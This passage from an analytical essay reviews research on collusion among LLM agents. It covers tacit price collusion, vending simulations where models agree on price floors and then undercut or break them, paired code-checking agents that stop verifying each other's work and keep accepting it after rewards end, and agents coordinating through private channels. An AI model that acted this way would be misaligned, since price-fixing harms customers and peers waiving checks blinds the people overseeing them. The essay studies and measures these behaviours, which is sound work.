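*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a market version of the trade in silence. Language models ran firms that sold several products, and they divided the products between them without being told to. Each firm largely stayed out of the other's market, much as the adviser leaves the accountant's contract alone. Such a division can also be ordinary specialisation, if each firm concentrates on what it makes most cheaply.

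### Does it count without an agreement?

Fish and colleagues call it "collusion" whenever learning programs produce prices above the competitive level and no human designed them to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise measures tacit collusion by how far behaviour departs from the single-round equilibrium. By this standard, two programs too crude to find the competitive price would count as colluding, so tests such as the one with short-sighted agents are needed to rule out incompetence.

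Keppo and colleagues defend the focus on outcomes by arguing that high prices harm consumers whatever their cause, and that nobody can yet verify how a language model reached its decision. They add that we can't verify how human executives coordinate either, and that enforcement against tacit collusion is based on their conduct.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that programs which collude without human intervention do not violate it, and proposes a way to make their conduct unlawful. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, finds a similar gap in European Union law, where companies may unwittingly let their programs coordinate prices without any explicit agreement. The manager would have the same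 difficulty if each man kept quiet in return for the other's silence, without either saying so. She could show that neither man told her about his doubts, but not that they had agreed to anything.

### Explicit pacts, and how agents break them

Agents that can send messages do make explicit agreements. In Vending-Bench, a simulation run by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, language models manage competing vending machines. In a summer 2026 test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran their machines for a simulated year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

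All three sellers were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, recounts that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This made it the cheapest seller on the street and reduced its margin by only one cent, from 65 cents to 64.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. It also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Breaking truces may have contributed, but the test had no comparison in which Opus 5 kept its truces.

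These pacts are collusion in the ordinary sense, because the agents discussed them and would have gained at their customers' expense. The agents broke them easily, which suggests that an explicit promise adds little without a credible threat of punishment. Agents that know when a simulated year ends also have less and less reason to keep a pact as the end approaches.

Models differ in how readily they propose such schemes. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to initiate price collusion, and in other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 was more reluctant, apparently because it expected bad consequences. It turned down one proposal as "risky and probably against the rules". A model that declines for this reason might accept if it thought nobody was checking.

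### Checkers that stop checking

Collusion can also undermine oversight. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that check each other's programming work over a series of episodes. An agent may accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete record of how the partner tested it. That record never fits into the agents' 200-character messages, so they can obey the rule only by rejecting everything. But the agents earn points for correct verdicts, and because the work is usually sound, they score higher by accepting it.

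Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and continued it under different conditions. He did this with 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
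| reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| penalty for breaking the rule, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| reward stops and one agent is replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The adviser and the accountant would give up their pact as soon as it stopped benefiting them. Most of these agents kept accepting each other's work after the rewards stopped, even though pairs that had never received a reward never did so. The figures may overstate how persistent the behaviour is in general, because Cahyono continued the experiment only with pairs that had started accepting within ten episodes.

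Replacing one agent stopped the joint acceptance, but the remaining agent kept accepting unverified work. With the reward gone, it did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, while the newcomer always refused. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. For GPT-6-Luna, joint acceptance returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Using a different model for the newcomer did not prevent this.

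This may not be collusion. An agent earns points from its own verdict, so it doesn't need its partner to accept in return, and neither gives anything up for the other. When one partner is replaced, the other's behaviour also looks more like a personal habit than one side of a bargain. Only 9 of the 45 pairs had made an explicit agreement when they first accepted each other's work, and none of the 9 were GPT-6-Luna pairs. Cahyono calls accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody can follow, and sees its persistence as the problem.

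His last test supports the milder reading. When he lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the agents read the full records and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had stopped obeying a rule because it was impossible to follow, and obeyed it again once they could, so they had not agreed to protect each other from scrutiny. An operator is still right to worry, because nobody was properly checking the work until the limit was lifted.

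### Measuring harm to the group

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on prices or promises. A team of agents shares a task, such as allocating software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and a function F gives the value of the result to the whole team. A subgroup colludes to degree Δ if its choices lower that value by at least Δ:

F(reference result) − F(result with the subgroup's choices) ≥ Δ

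The baseline is ideally the best possible result, or in practice what the same team achieves without collusion. Two agents who divide the work sensibly don't lower the team's result, so they are only coordinating. If they leave the unpleasant jobs to everyone else and the team does worse, they are colluding.

The formula alone would also count honest mistakes, so Nakamura and colleagues had a language model judge the agents' conversations as well. The two measures often gave different results. In what they call "collusion on paper", agents planned a scheme in their messages, but their actions did not carry it out. Somebody who reads only the messages would overestimate the harm, but the messages can reveal failed attempts that the results may not show.

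In one set of experiments, two agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude. Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to do so. The experimenters call this "unprompted collusion", which seems too strong for the message they print as an example. In it, one agent tells another which job it is taking, explains that it has the right skills, and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. This is ordinary coordination, except that the rest of the team couldn't read the message.

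### Silence across a network

An investigator can compare a price with the competitive level, but a trade in silence leaves nothing similar to observe, since each contract has one supporter and no critic. With the influence model, however, one can calculate what the manager would believe if all her influencers spoke, given the trust network, the update rule and everyone's private opinions. In the example, she would then reject both contracts, whereas she accepts both under the pact. This difference is the harm, much as in the formula of Nakamura and colleagues.

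The trust network also determines whose silence is useful. If the manager did not trust the accountant, his objections to A would have no effect, and the adviser would have no reason to offer him anything. If she also trusted a lawyer who said both contracts were unsafe, the lawyer's objections alone would keep her from accepting either. Under the unanimity rule, a pact has to include everyone the manager trusts who would otherwise object.

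This makes large pacts hard to sustain. Suppose n influencers each promote one contract, all of them think the others' contracts are unsafe, and the gains are 3 and 1 as before. The pact still gives each of them 3. If everybody objects to everything, each gets n − 1. A lone cheat gets n + 2, because one objection is enough to stop each of the other contracts. The pact then holds only if

δ ≥ (n − 1)/3

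The threshold is ⅓ for two influencers and ⅔ for three. It reaches 1 for four, because four influencers do just as well by being open. The pattern was less regular for Keppo and colleagues' sellers. Three sellers charged more than two did, but four or five charged less. Under majority rule, the manager would tolerate a few critics, so the pact would not need to include everyone.

Silence can have innocent causes, such as shyness or a division of labour in which each person speaks only about what they know best. In a pact, each man's silence depends on the other's. If the adviser starts objecting to the accountant's contracts soon after the accountant objects to his, they probably had an understanding. An experiment with AI agents could test this by varying whether two agents see each other's messages and whether they expect to meet again. Reticent agents would stay silent regardless, while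 agents in a pact would do so only if they could see each other's messages and expected to meet again. None of the experiments on prices, vending machines or code checking tests whether agents trade silence in this way.

The manager's simplest defence is to ask both men for their opinions on both contracts. In a game of influence this ends the pact, because they can't lie. Outside the model, they could agree to praise each other's contracts instead, and she would hear two favourable opinions on each.
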